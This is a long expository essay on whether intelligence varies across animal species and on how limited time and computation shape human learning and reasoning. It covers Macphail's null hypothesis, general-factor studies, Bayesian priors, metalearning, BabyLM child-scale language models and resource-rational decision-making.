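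Macphail's case depends on how often an animal's failure has turned out to have a cause other than low intelligence. An animal may do badly because it can't see the signal well, isn't hungry enough or lacks the hands the task requires. Psychologists call these contextual variables. Researchers can't make them equal for two species. They can't, for example, make a goldfish exactly as hungry as a rat. But they can test the failing species at many levels of hunger, and with different rewards and equipment, to see whether it ever succeeds. Macphail noted that researchers rarely did this because it takes so long.

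One of his examples concerns disappointment. When rats that had been running down an alley for 256 food pellets suddenly found only 16, they slowed to below the speed of rats that had always received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 swam as fast as before. M. E. Bitterman, who had tested the goldfish, concluded that fish do not form expectations. But he later found that goldfish could associate a colour with a line they had seen alongside it, the kind of learning he had thought they lacked. Other researchers found that, with certain kinds of reward, rats switched to a smaller amount do not slow to below the speed of rats that always received that amount. Research on pigeons took a similar course. In 1981 researchers reported that pigeons were worse than rats at remembering which arms of a maze they had visited, and suggested that pigeons had a poor memory for such events.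 Four years later another team made small changes to the maze and the training, and its pigeons did as well as the earlier rats.

Macphail also made a positive argument from the fact that animals with very different ways of life show many of the same learning phenomena, even in artificial tasks that their ancestors never faced. He thought it implausible that many unrelated specialisations would all produce these same abilities as by-products. He suggested that vertebrates share a way of detecting causes by forming associations, because every niche contains causes and effects. On this account, minds fit a problem that all vertebrates face.

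Macphail's argument is weakest where it moves from "no proven difference" to "no difference". Many experiments test only a handful of animals from each species, so they would miss all but the largest differences. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because a defender can always propose another contextual variable. Macphail said that a series of failures under varied conditions would change his mind, but he did not think anyone had yet produced enough of them. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) reviews later research on birds and concludes that species do differ in intelligence, and that association alone does not explain everything birds do.

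Food-storing birds are a less decisive counterexample than they may seem. Macphail imagined two species of bird that perform alike on every laboratory task, although only one learns songs. He would call them equally intelligent because he did not count song learning as part of general ability, and he could treat memory for hidden food the same way. However, Healy notes that food-storing birds also did well on spatial memory tasks that involved no storing. Their spatial memory therefore extends beyond storing food, the behaviour that probably favoured its evolution, but it is still much narrower than general intelligence.

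### Can researchers separate the mind from the body?

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object to Macphail's method because they argue that perception and movement are part of cognition, so an experimenter who tries to cancel them out discards much of what evolved. A bat learns about its surroundings largely through echoes. An octopus explores its surroundings with arms that contain most of its neurons, and an arm keeps exploring even after amputation.

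One of their examples is a 2023 study in which Elias Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues showed monkeys a conjuring trick. The experimenter held food in one hand and pretended to take it with the other. The second hand's thumb was hidden, so an onlooker would assume that it had gripped the food. The trick fooled capuchin monkeys 81% of the time and squirrel monkeys 93% of the time, but marmosets, whose thumbs cannot grip that way, only 6% of the time. The monkeys' expectations about a human hand apparently depended on what their own hands could do.

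Another example is the A-not-B task, a test for babies. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, then in place B while the baby watches. Young babies often reach for A again, and many psychologists took this to mean that babies of that age did not yet understand that hidden objects continue to exist. But a baby that fails may pass if the experimenter attaches weights to its arms or stands it up during part of the test. That result is hard to explain if the test measures only the baby's concept of an object.

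Barton and Barrett's argument is a good reason to distrust a single ranking of species, since animals with different bodies may not be doing the same task even with identical equipment. It is less convincing as an argument against controls. A biologist who studies memory needs to know whether a bird failed to find seeds because it couldn't see them. The colour test with nutcrackers was a useful control of this kind.

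### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published one of the largest comparisons of animal minds. They tested the self-control of 567 animals from 36 species, including apes, monkeys, elephants, dogs, rodents and birds. One test was a version of the A-not-B task with food in place of a toy. In the other, animals learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then switched to a transparent cylinder, and the animals had to go round to the end again rather than reach straight for the food they could now see.

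Species with larger brains generally scored higher, and absolute brain size predicted scores better than brain size relative to body size did. Among primates, species with more varied diets also scored higher, while social group size made no significant difference.

This is evidence that species differ in something broader than memory for seeds, but two tests of self-control are a narrow basis for conclusions about intelligence. Barton and Barrett also point out that the species differ greatly in eyesight and in how well they can follow a moving hand, and these differences affect the results. In 2016 Sarah Jelbert and colleagues found that New Caledonian crows did poorly on the A-not-B task, but crows that had first practised following hand movements did about as well as great apes. In the same year Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens succeeded on every trial of the cylinder task,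 matching the best apes, although a raven's brain is less than a twentieth the size of a chimpanzee's.

### Is there a general factor in animals?

People who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a common factor called g. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed studies that looked for g in other animals and found results consistent with it in rodents and primates. For example, in 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including a water maze and a test of telling odours apart. One factor accounted for 38% of the variation in their scores.

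That percentage sounds more impressive than it is. If every pair of tests in a set of n has the same correlation r, the largest factor accounts for

share = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With five unrelated tests, r is 0 and the share is still 20%. A share of 38% requires an average correlation of only about 0.23, at which one score predicts about 5% of the variation in another (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Poirier and colleagues combined 555 such correlations from studies of animals and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% interval from 0.087 to 0.287. Animals that do well on one test tend to do better on others, but one score predicts only about 3% of the variation in another. The true link may be stronger, because noise in animal tests weakens correlations, but some of it may come from health, hunger or boldness. Burkart and colleagues accept that researchers still have to show that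 a common factor in animals really is general intelligence.

Even a strong g within each species would not show that one species is more intelligent than another. Suppose that three animals from each of two species take two memory tests:

| Animal | Memory for places | Memory for colours |
|---|---|---|
| Species A, animal 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Species A, animal 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Species A, animal 3 | 10 | 4 |
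| Species B, animal 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Species B, animal 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Species B, animal 3 | 4 | 10 |

Within each species, scores on places and colours are perfectly correlated, perhaps because healthier animals do better at everything. But every member of A scores higher than every member of B on places and lower on colours, so the correlation across all six animals is −0.86.

Researchers have to compare species over many tasks to find out whether they differ in general ability. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues did something close to this for 62 primate species. They counted published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food, and corrected for how much each species had been studied. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many of the others, and a single factor accounted for over 65% of the variation. This is better evidence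 that some primates are more intelligent in general, though the behaviours overlap, since an animal often needs a tool to extract food. The pattern may not extend far beyond primates. The biologist Dornhaus looks at a much wider range of animals, including insects and fish, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* and concludes that one cognitive ability is a poor predictor of others.

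### Crows and apes

Crows and apes are both good at solving problems, but their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, and many of its other descendants show little of this skill. Crows and apes therefore probably evolved it separately, which biologists call convergent evolution. In 2004 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued that the two groups had converged on causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and planning, partly because both have to deal with complicated social lives and with food that is hard to find or extract.

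In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight ravens a set of tests based on one for apes, covering quantities, causes, communication and other topics. The ravens did about as well as 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans had done, except on spatial tasks. The sample was small and the birds were hand-raised, but the result is hard to explain if bird and ape minds are just collections of unrelated specialisations. It is what one would expect if similar problems produce similar abilities, even in brains with very different structures.

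Barton and Barrett accept that species can evolve similar behaviour independently, but they warn against assuming that the same mental process produces it. They point out that researchers ask whether crows are "feathered apes" but never whether apes are wingless crows. They also doubt that a long social life, the usual explanation for the intelligence of crows and apes, can explain intelligence in general, because octopuses are flexible and good at solving problems, yet most live alone and die young.

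### Stories about why abilities evolved

Gould and Lewontin warned in 1979 that some traits are only by-products, and their warning applies to explanations like these. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. Artists decorated these spaces so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had planned the building around them. Similarly, a by-product can look designed for its present use. Gould and Lewontin also complained that when evidence refutes one adaptive story, biologists tend to look for another without asking whether the trait is an adaptation at all.

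Macphail describes an evolutionary explanation that failed a test. Rats in a maze tend to avoid the place where they last found food. Some researchers explained this as an adaptation to food that soon runs out in any one spot. A stream doesn't run out, so if they were right, a thirsty rat should go back to where it last drank. But in experiments, thirsty rats moved on just as readily as hungry ones.

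Macphail required researchers to show that different ecological conditions produce different behaviour, both between and within species. In 1987 he knew of no such demonstration for intelligence. The later comparisons of chickadees from harsh and mild climates largely meet his standard for spatial memory. For general ability, the best evidence may be Benjamin Ashton and colleagues' 2018 study of 56 wild Australian magpies. One factor accounted for about 64% of the variation in the birds' scores on four tasks, far more than in the mice. Magpies from larger groups scored higher, and higher-scoring females raised more young. But the link with group size appeared only as young birds grew up, so it may come from social experience rather than inheritance.

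### How both kinds of ability can evolve

Dornhaus compares two kinds of bee to explain why some niches favour broad abilities and others narrow ones. Some solitary bees in the American Southwest feed from a single species of cactus and know from birth how to recognise and handle its flowers. Bumblebees can learn to get food from almost any flower, and even from tunnels and mazes that scientists build, but a beginner may spend a long time learning what a flower is. That time is worth spending if the best behaviour differs between generations but stays predictable within one lifetime. If the best behaviour never changes, inborn knowledge saves the time spent learning, and if it changes too fast, learned behaviour is soon out of date. Dornhaus admits that biologists are better at explaining such differences in hindsight than at predicting what will evolve.

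Burkart and colleagues propose that humans and other vertebrates have two kinds of specialised mental skill. Some skills develop automatically, with largely fixed content. Animals learn the others with the help of general intelligence, and these become fast and automatic with practice, as reading does in people. They expect the balance between the two kinds to vary widely among species.

How an animal was raised can help show which kind of skill it has when its adult performance does not. In 2005 Ben Kenward and colleagues reported on young New Caledonian crows they had raised by hand. Two of the birds had never seen anyone use a tool, yet both began to poke twigs into crevices to get food. Tool use, the species' best-known sign of intelligence, therefore seems to be at least partly inborn.

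## How a short life shapes learning

A crow whose tool use is partly inborn has less to learn, and the benefit depends on how much time the animal has. Limited time is the first of Griffiths's three human limits, and he describes it on three timescales.

People have the least time to learn about dangers. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would probably not live to see them all. Griffiths compares people's quick learning of categories like this with a baby gazelle's ability to run soon after birth, since both make up for a lack of time to prepare.

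The longest timescale is a whole life. Someone who lives to 80 and sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 467,000 hours. Machines can learn from far more experience. AlphaGo's simulated games amounted to several human lifetimes of play. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of nonstop speech.

The time a person has left to use new knowledge affects how much of it is worth gathering.

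### Exploring and exploiting

To exploit is to choose whatever looks best on present knowledge. To explore is to try something that may look worse, in order to learn about it. Suppose a familiar tree yields 5 pieces of fruit on every visit. An untried tree has a 0.3 chance of yielding 10 on every visit, and otherwise it always yields nothing. A first visit to the new tree brings in 3 pieces on average, which is 2 fewer than the familiar tree. But after that visit the forager knows which tree is better and can go there every time. Over N visits, trying the new tree first is worth on average

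3 + (N − 1)(0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5) = 6.5N − 3.5,

and never trying it is worth 5N.

| Visits left (N) | Try the new tree first | Stay with the familiar tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 15 |
| 20 | 126.5 | 100 |

Exploring is worthwhile once N reaches 3. If the chance of a good tree were only 0.1, exploring would not be worthwhile until N reached 10. The calculation assumes that one visit reveals everything, that the trees never change and that the forager can survive a day without food. When the world does change, knowledge goes out of date, so even an old forager has reason to keep exploring.

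Griffiths concludes that people should shift from exploring to exploiting as they age, and that a longer life makes it worth exploring for longer. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that childhood is partly an adaptation for exploring. Adults feed and protect children, so children can try things that bring no immediate reward.

Some experiments support her. In 2017 Gopnik and colleagues, including Griffiths, showed people evidence that a machine worked by an unusual rule. Preschool children accepted the rule most readily, followed by older children, then adolescents and adults. But when the evidence was about people's behaviour, adolescents were among the most flexible, so flexibility does not simply decline with age. In 2022 Emily Liquin and Gopnik used a task in which exploring could lead to losses. Adults tended to avoid options that looked likely to lose, and so never discovered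 how the task worked. Young children explored more and learned more, although they too expected to lose by exploring. Adults who saw the kind of evidence that children had gathered learned as well as children did, which suggests that the two groups differed mainly in what they chose to try.

These experiments show that children explore more than adults, but not that selection lengthened childhood to allow more exploration. A large brain may take many years to grow, with exploration as a by-product. Children also know less than adults and have tried fewer of their options, so they would have more reason to explore even if they had no more years ahead of them than adults do.

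### Inductive bias and Bayes' rule

Exploring gives a learner more data, and suitable initial expectations help it learn more from the data it has. Inductive bias is everything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. The rats that blamed their illness on a taste, rather than a light or a noise, had an inductive bias that usually leads rats to the right cause.

Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to combine expectations with evidence. For two competing rules, it is

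odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if rule A is true / probability if rule B is true).

Suppose A is true and each example is four times as probable under A as under B. A learner who starts at even odds has odds of 4 to 1 in favor of A after one example, 16 to 1 after two and 64 to 1 after three. A second learner starts by giving A a probability of only 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999.

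| Examples seen | Confidence in A, starting at even odds | Confidence in A, starting at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| 7 | Over 99.9% | 94.3% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 98.5% |

The first learner passes 95% after three examples and the second needs eight. Five extra examples may not matter to someone learning a card game, but they would to someone learning about tigers, because any encounter could be fatal. The gap widens when each example is weaker evidence. If each one favours A by only 11 to 10, the first learner needs 31 examples and the second needs 104.

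The second learner also has a strong bias, but toward the wrong rule. If B had been true, that learner would have been nearly right before seeing any evidence. A learner who gives the true rule a probability of zero will never find it, however much evidence arrives. A good inductive bias therefore suits the world the learner will meet, so it makes sense to look for its origin in a species' niche.

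Bayes' rule describes what an ideal learner would conclude, and using it doesn't assume that neurons carry out the calculation. Griffiths uses it to state hypotheses about human biases precisely enough to test. He points out that engineers usually need good biases less than people do, because they can often collect more data. In what the AI researcher Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson" of his field, getting more data has often worked better than careful design. People don't have that option. Griffiths expects machines to learn more like people where data are scarce, as in particle physics, or where software has to adapt quickly to a new user.

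### Learning a good starting point

Metalearning means learning, over many tasks, a starting point from which each new task can be learned quickly. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a learner practises one task for a short time. In the outer loop, an algorithm changes the learner's starting point so that the next round of practice will go better. A common version, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), looks for the starting weights θ that minimise

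L(θ) = Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ).

Here Lₜ is the error on task t, and φₜ denotes the weights after one step of learning that task. The gradient ∇Lₜ(θ) points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the learner steps the opposite way, and α sets the size of the step. MAML measures the error after the step, so it favors starting weights that lead to low error once the learner has taken it.

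For example, a learner might have a single weight and two tasks, whose correct answers are 8 and 12. The error is the squared distance from the correct answer, and α is 0.25, so one step moves the weight halfway to the answer.

| Starting weight | After one step on each task | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 6 | 16 + 36 = 52 |
| 10 | 9 and 11 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

A weight of 10 is a good starting point for learning either task, though it isn't the right answer to either. The outer loop would reach it by raising the starting weight from 0 in small steps.

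Griffiths compares the inner loop to learning within one life and the outer loop to evolution, which adjusts what an animal is born with. On this view, evolution did something like pre-training a neural network on a large body of data, and each person then adds a short period of learning. Standard machine learning does both jobs in a single step. Griffiths adds that tuning the starting point makes sense only if the learner's own data are limited, because with enough data a learner could often manage from a poor start.

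MAML is only loosely comparable to evolution. It calculates how a small change to each starting weight would affect later learning, then changes all the weights in the direction that helps. Mutations arise whether or not they help, and they spread if their bearers leave more offspring. Selection can therefore favour a bias that makes an animal less accurate. An animal that often mistakes shadows for tigers loses a little time, but it is less likely to miss a real tiger and be killed.

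The two processes also pass on different things. MAML passes on a complete set of starting weights. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Genes can't specify the strength of each connection, so they guide how the brain grows instead. They don't contain English vocabulary either. A baby can grow up speaking any language, including ones none of its ancestors spoke, whereas a language model's pre-training usually includes a vast amount of text in the language it is later tested in. Like pre-training, evolution gives later learning a better start, but it doesn't supply the facts.

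### Giving a network a learned prior

Even if evolution works differently, engineers can use metalearning to test how starting with useful biases would affect a machine's learning. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried this with language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They used metalearning to build a network with a bias they chose, not to explain how people acquired their own biases.

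McCoy and Griffiths began with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Its rule resembles the way English speakers can keep adding phrases, as in "under the vase on the table in the library". The researchers wrote a program that generates such languages, more often producing those with short definitions. They generated thousands of languages and used MAML to find starting weights from which a network could learn any of them from a few strings. The network's task was always to predict the next symbol.

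They then tested the network on 56 new formal languages. A standard network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program built for the purpose, while the network with the learned start needed nearly as few as the Bayesian program. It took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, whereas the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days. The network could also learn from 8.5 million words of parents' speech to their children, a task too large for the Bayesian program. From this speech, it learned recursion, in which a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind, better than a standard network did.

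*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network acquired a prior. A prior in Bayes' rule keeps influencing the learner as evidence comes in. MAML only sets the network's starting weights, which ordinary training can then change to any values. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it began to memorise its examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

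They also found that the original test was too easy, because it covered only the 25 most common strings in each language. Each string in one of the languages is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After training on 1,000 of these strings, none with more than 16 A's, the network got a perfect score on the original test. It stopped at the right point for strings with up to 38 A's, but too early for all longer ones. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself, which works at any length.

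This is a convincing criticism of the claim that the network resembles a Bayesian learner, but it does less to weaken the broader point that a better start reduces the data a network needs. Going from 16 to 38 is real generalisation, and people also lose track of sentences with even three or four nested clauses. The need to stop training early is a more serious weakness, because children don't forget how to generalise if they keep hearing their language.

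### How much language children and machines receive

Children learn a language from very little data by the standards of current AI. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, cite an estimate that children encounter about 50 million words by the age of five, when they handle sentence structure almost as well as adults. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, give ranges for the amount of language data in early childhood and in the training of many current language models. Many developers no longer publish exact figures for their training data, but Alibaba did for Qwen3, the model family it released in 2025.

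| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Child by age five | About 50 million words |
| Children during early development | 10 million to 100 million words |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Over 400 billion tokens |
| Many current language models | 1 trillion to 10 trillion words or so |
| Qwen3 (2025) | About 36 trillion tokens |

By Feng and Frank's figures, a current model trains on between ten thousand and a million times as many words as a young child hears. Qwen3 trained on about 720,000 tokens for every word a five-year-old has heard.

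These ratios exaggerate the difference in some respects. A language model also learns law, chemistry and programming, often in dozens of languages, so it does not use all those trillions of words to reach the level of a five-year-old. A child also learns a great deal from more than words, because people point at things, respond to what the child says and speak in a tone that helps show what they mean.

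Language models seem to need more text than any child hears to develop some abilities. A large language model can quickly pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but it acquires this ability through slow training. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, cite evidence that the internal mechanism behind this ability develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children learn from a few examples long before they have heard that much language.

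### Training models on child-sized data

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a yearly contest to train the best language model on a limited amount of text. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the two standard tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited rereading, so that a model can see at most 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the larger, counting repeats. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that with so little data, a model's inductive bias, which includes the network's design and starting weights, dominates the result.

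One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best of the models they reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%. Ten times as much text added only five points, so much of the learning these tests measure happens within the first 10 million words.

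Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists regard as hardest to learn from examples. To turn "the boy who is sleeping is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one gives "is the boy who sleeping is hungry?" Children rarely hear sentences that would rule out the simpler rule of moving the first "is", yet they learn the correct one. Models with the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, barely beat chance on question formation, and they failed in much the same way whether they were trained on 10 million words or 50 million. Some linguists conclude from children's success that people are born with biases specific to language. Bazin and colleagues argue that the models' results neither prove nor refute this, since no model has yet learned the constructions from as little data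 as a child gets.

Attempts to make training more like a child's experience have had little effect. Models trained on 4.3 million words of speech to and by children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Charpentier and colleagues report that a popular approach in 2025 was to present easier text first, as parents tend to do, but the most effective approaches changed the network's design or its training task. Another track let models learn from images as well as text, and its only entry scored below the organisers' own models. These results suggest that the important difference between children and models lies more in the learner than in the choice of words, although captioned images reproduce little of a child's experience.

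Progress has also been slow. In the 100-million-word track of 2025, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the best version of the previous year's winner averaged 63.0. In the smaller track, the best new entry was ahead by one point.

The fourth edition took place in 2026. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the public leaderboard of the 10-million-word track on 8 September. An autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine did the literature research, experiments and analysis to develop it. The model's overall score was 42.25, and the best model from another team scored 41.80. The score averages nine measures, including how well a model's predictions match human reading times, so it is not the percentage of English that the model understands.

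The separate measures are more informative. The ten leading entries that Yang and colleagues compare scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, below the 81% from 2024, when models could reread their text without limit. On questions about everyday physical actions, the entries scored 36% to 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%. They scored 17% to 29% on tracking objects that someone moves from place to place, where guessing would give 20% because the 2025 version of that test offered five answers.

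A model can stay within a word limit and still benefit indirectly from more language than a child hears. *Qwenfant* (2026), which ranked first in the new multilingual track at submission, learned from text that a large language model had summarised and translated. The summaries were short, but a model trained on vastly more text had selected their content.

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used more natural data, which 20 families recorded at home with cameras worn by their young children. A model trained on all the families' speech, about 2.8 million tokens, chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time on a simpler test than BLiMP. It performed at chance on basic knowledge of the world. In their later study, Feng and Frank trained separate models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children. Every model predicted speech from its own child's home better than speech from other homes.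 About 95% of that advantage came from words that were missing from a model's training data, such as names and household terms, though these were only 6% of the words in the test. At this scale, much of what a network learns is which words a family uses.

### Can a machine match a five-year-old's sentences?

In 2026 Griffiths claimed that no AI system given the data of a five-year-old can match the child's sentences. The BabyLM results support this claim for present systems. Models in the larger track can train on twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard, reading each up to ten times, and they still fall short of people. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study of whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, such as by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children.

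However, most of these tests ask a model to choose between sentences, whereas the claim is about producing them. A model could prefer the right sentence in most pairs and still write nonsense. It can also write fluently but choose poorly. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li showed that very small models could write fluent short stories using words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. This doesn't contradict the claim, because the models trained on several times as much text as a five-year-old has heard, and larger language models had written that text.

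The word "can" makes the claim harder to defend. Children learn to speak from this amount of experience, so a brain with the right inductive bias can do it, and no one has shown that a machine could not have an equally good bias. McCoy and Griffiths themselves reduced the data a network needs by giving it a better starting point, though only for languages much simpler than English.

Whether their method would count depends on what "given the data of a five-year-old" allows. Suppose a developer used thousands of invented languages to find good starting weights, and then trained the network on 50 million words of English. The network would have had a child's amount of English but far more practice at learning languages. A child does not start from random connections either, so although someone could call the extra practice cheating, a ban on all preparation would leave only the child with the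 benefit of evolution.

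## How one limited brain shapes thinking

Limited computation is the second of Griffiths's three human limits. A person has only one brain with which to use what they have learned. The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest. One Nvidia H100, a chip many developers have used to train language models, can draw 700 watts, and a training run may need thousands of them.

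The same brain has to handle every task, so a driver may stop talking while merging into fast traffic. Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* that the brain's energy supply severely restricts working memory, the amount of information a person can handle at once. In their view, people cope by breaking complicated problems into simpler ones, for example by memorising the intermediate steps of a difficult route.

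Griffiths uses this limit to explain a paradox. Psychologists see people as error-prone and often irrational, while computer scientists admire how efficiently one person can solve a wide range of problems. Both may be right, because a mind with limited computing power has to take shortcuts, which sometimes fail, and has to be good at deciding where to direct its effort.

### When to stop thinking

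Rational metareasoning means choosing how much and what to think by weighing better decisions against the cost of thinking. AI researchers developed the idea around 1990 for programs that had to act before they could finish calculating. The classical theory of rational choice tells an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. That theory ignores the work of finding the action. A metareasoner instead chooses the computation c that maximises

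maxₐ E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c).

Here u(x) is the value of an outcome x, and E_c[u(x) | a] is the expected value of action a according to the computation's estimates. The first term is therefore the expected value of the best action the agent can identify after thinking. The cost term includes time, energy and the lost chance to think about something else.

Suppose that the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, and that more thought improves accuracy by smaller and smaller amounts.

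| Units of thought | Accuracy | Expected utility | Minus cost, at 0.5 a unit | Minus cost, at 0.1 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 8.0 | **7.0** | 7.8 |
| 3 | 84% | 8.4 | 6.9 | **8.1** |

If each unit of time reduces utility by 0.5, it is best to stop at two units. A third would prevent some mistakes, but that would add only 0.4 to the expected utility. If each unit reduces utility by only 0.1, it is best to go on to three. If the right choice were worth 20, the third unit would add 0.8 and would be worthwhile in both cases. So people should make more mistakes when their time is more valuable or when little depends on the answer.

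People who calculated how much thought each decision deserved would waste the effort they were trying to save. They don't need to, because evolution or practice can produce a rule of thumb, or heuristic, that usually strikes a good balance. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that psychologists look for such heuristics by asking how a mind with given limits could best use them. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) defines the best heuristic as the one with the highest expected utility minus expected cost, among those a particular brain could run in a particular environment.

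### Subgoals and the Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion (4.3 × 10¹⁹) positions, each at most 20 moves from the solution. Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as a gigantic lookup table with little underlying structure. Storing the best next move for every position, at one byte each, would fill about 43 million one-terabyte drives. In practice, programs combine smaller tables with a search, but even that is far more than anyone can do in their head.

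The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's Cube use methods that take about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred move sequences and work through subgoals such as completing one side. A short booklet can explain such a method in full.

Subgoals save effort because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A Rubik's Cube allows 18 different moves at each turn, so there are 18²⁰ sequences of 20 moves, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵. If a solver instead divides a 50-move solution into ten stages of five moves, each stage has 18⁵ possible sequences, or about 1.9 million, and all ten stages together have about 19 million. This solution is 30 moves longer than a 20-move one, but the solver avoids nearly all of the search.

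Real stages are less even than this, and 19 million sequences would still be too many for a person, so solvers reuse sequences that they or others worked out earlier. A sequence that takes an hour to learn and saves two minutes per cube makes up for that hour after 30 cubes. Griffiths treats such reuse as another case of metareasoning, in which a person decides which known procedures to use on a new problem. He suggests that it helps people manage such a wide range of tasks.

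He also concludes that subgoals result from limited computation and are not necessary for intelligence, since a powerful enough system could plan all the way to the final goal. Go experts have called some AI moves alien because they could not see what the moves were for. The program may have chosen such a move only because it slightly improved the expected result many moves later. However, no computer can examine every continuation of a game of Go. AlphaGo relied on learned estimates of which moves and positions were promising, so it also took shortcuts, though different ones from a human player's.

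### Satisficing and ecological rationality

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that a good way of making decisions has to suit both the environment and the mind's limits. He proposed that people often satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough without looking for the best one. He thought people raise or lower their standards with experience, but he did not require those standards to be ideal.

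Resource rationality is an attempt to work out what "good enough" should be. Suppose that flats for rent vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, that new ones keep appearing, and that each viewing takes time and trouble worth 2 points of quality. If someone has found a flat of quality t, one more viewing would improve on it by an average of (100 − t)²/200. That gain equals 2 points when t is 80, so the resource-rational strategy is to satisfice, taking the first flat that scores at least 80. If each viewing took time and trouble worth 8 points, the threshold would be 60.

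Lieder and Griffiths took this standard from bounded optimality, an idea in AI. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine. Some program always meets this standard, whereas a real mind often can't meet the classical one.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer developed Simon's ideas in another direction. His theory of ecological rationality is that people use simple heuristics that exploit patterns in their surroundings. In one well-known case, he and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. Fewer than two-thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, while all of the Germans did. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, and people tend to hear of larger cities first, so choosing the name they recognised worked well.

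The heuristic saved effort without sacrificing accuracy. In the theory that people weigh accuracy against effort, by contrast, a person accepts more errors in order to think less. The two theories differ on what would happen if thinking took no effort. Someone who had been cutting thought short to save effort would think for longer, while someone whose simple rule was already more accurate than the alternatives would have no reason to give it up. The theories can also agree, because any weighing of accuracy against effort favors a rule that is both easier to use and more accurate. They differ more in method. Lieder and Griffiths complain that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one people will use, and they want to derive the answer from the task and the limits of the mind.

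### Can a suitable cost excuse any error?

Someone who stops after one unit of thought looks irrational if each unit subtracts 0.5 from their reward. But if a researcher assumes that each unit subtracts 1.5, stopping at one is the best policy. If researchers can choose this number after seeing the behaviour, no error counts against the theory. Some of the commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article raised versions of this objection. The objection also applies to the type of limit, since a researcher might attribute one error to limited memory and another to lack of time.

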